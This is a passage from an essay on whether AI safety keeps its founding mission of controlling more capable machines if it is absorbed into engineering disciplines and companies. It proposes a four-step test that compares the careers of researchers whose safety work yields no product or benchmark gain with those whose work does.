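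The argument that absorption is a loss of mission assumes that AI safety had a single mission, but its early members had different aims. Someone who went to DeepMind to build highly intelligent machines might see work at an AI company as what they set out to do.

The field is still divided. Ngo roughly separates people close to effective altruism, including most company safety teams and the main donor, from people close to LessWrong. He feels distant from the second group because he disagrees with the way many of its members think about politics. If such differences are common, the donors could consider an outcome a success even if some of the theorists they once funded consider it a defeat.

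*AI Safety for Everyone* more directly challenges the premise that AI safety's original mission was to prevent extinction. If the field grew out of decades of work on safe and reliable machines, then people worried about extinction narrowed an older mission, and absorption into engineering would restore it.

This is a fair history of safe machines in general, but a less convincing one of the field the donors funded. Engineers were already studying noisy data without help from effective altruists, who gave money because they thought hardly anyone was working on the greatest danger. If their grants result in more research on noisy data, they can reasonably say they didn't get what they paid for.

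Still, the founders had enough in common to make a judgement possible. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell all asked how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Most of the donors cared about the same question, and scalable oversight, a problem on the 2016 list, is one version of it. The founders disagreed about how likely disaster was and whether to build such machines at all, but they had the same danger in mind.

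A host discipline could therefore lose this shared problem even though the field never had a single programme. The loss wouldn't matter equally to everyone. A researcher who joined to make lending software fairer might not miss the problem of control, and she could reasonably object to the claim that the field had abandoned its mission.

### A test of whether the mission survives

A host will usually reward work on the founding problem if that work also produces something else the host values. A company will promote someone whose safety research makes its chatbot sell better, and a machine-learning conference will accept a method that improves a benchmark score. These decisions are little evidence of whether the mission has survived, because the host would have made them even if it didn't care about the founding problem.

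A better test is whether the host rewards work on the founding problem when it yields no product or benchmark gain. Suppose a researcher shows that a popular method of supervising AI systems stops working once the system is more capable than its supervisors. Anyone who relies on the method needs to know this, but she has no replacement to offer, her result doesn't raise any score, and her employer can't sell it.

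For a university researcher, the test is whether her result helps her get tenure. For a company researcher, it is whether she can publish the result, keep her job and persuade her managers to change their plans. The test needs a different idea of gain for older fields. Operations research failed it whenever a department gave no credit for a useful port study because the study contained no new method.

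An outsider could apply the test in four steps.

1. Write down the founding problem before looking at any careers, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result.
2. Ask a mixed panel, including people from the field and sceptics from the host discipline, to pick good work on that problem. The panel shouldn't know what happened to the researchers afterwards.
3. Separate the work that improved a product or a benchmark from the work that didn't.
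4. Compare the researchers' jobs, promotions and grants several years later, including those who left research.

Suppose the panel picks 20 researchers with a product or benchmark gain and 20 without one. After six years, 12 of the first group and five of the second have permanent posts. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a 95% range from about 6 to 64. This would be a warning sign, but measuring a difference of that size to within 10 points would require about 165 people in each group. There may not yet be that many people whose work fits the second group.

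The panel would probably disagree about quality. Ngo might admire a paper that a machine-learning professor considers too vague to be proved wrong. It would be best to record these disagreements and repeat the comparison using only the work that both sides rated highly.

A host discipline can pass this test without solving the problem, since it may reward good attempts that fail. Failing the test hardly matters in a field like bridge building, where builders don't need special rewards for preventing collapse because their clients already insist on it. The test is most useful for dangers that customers and reviewers are unlikely to notice.

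There is not yet enough evidence to tell whether AI safety would keep its mission if it were absorbed. The main conferences publish few papers on scheming or control, but that may be because few people submit them. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over faults that customers would have noticed, so that decision doesn't show whether companies would act on faults that customers wouldn't notice. The British government's alignment fund is better evidence that the mission can survive, since it pays for research that doesn't have to improve a product. A stronger sign would be permanent jobs for the researchers it supports, including those whose main result was that a promising method doesn't work.
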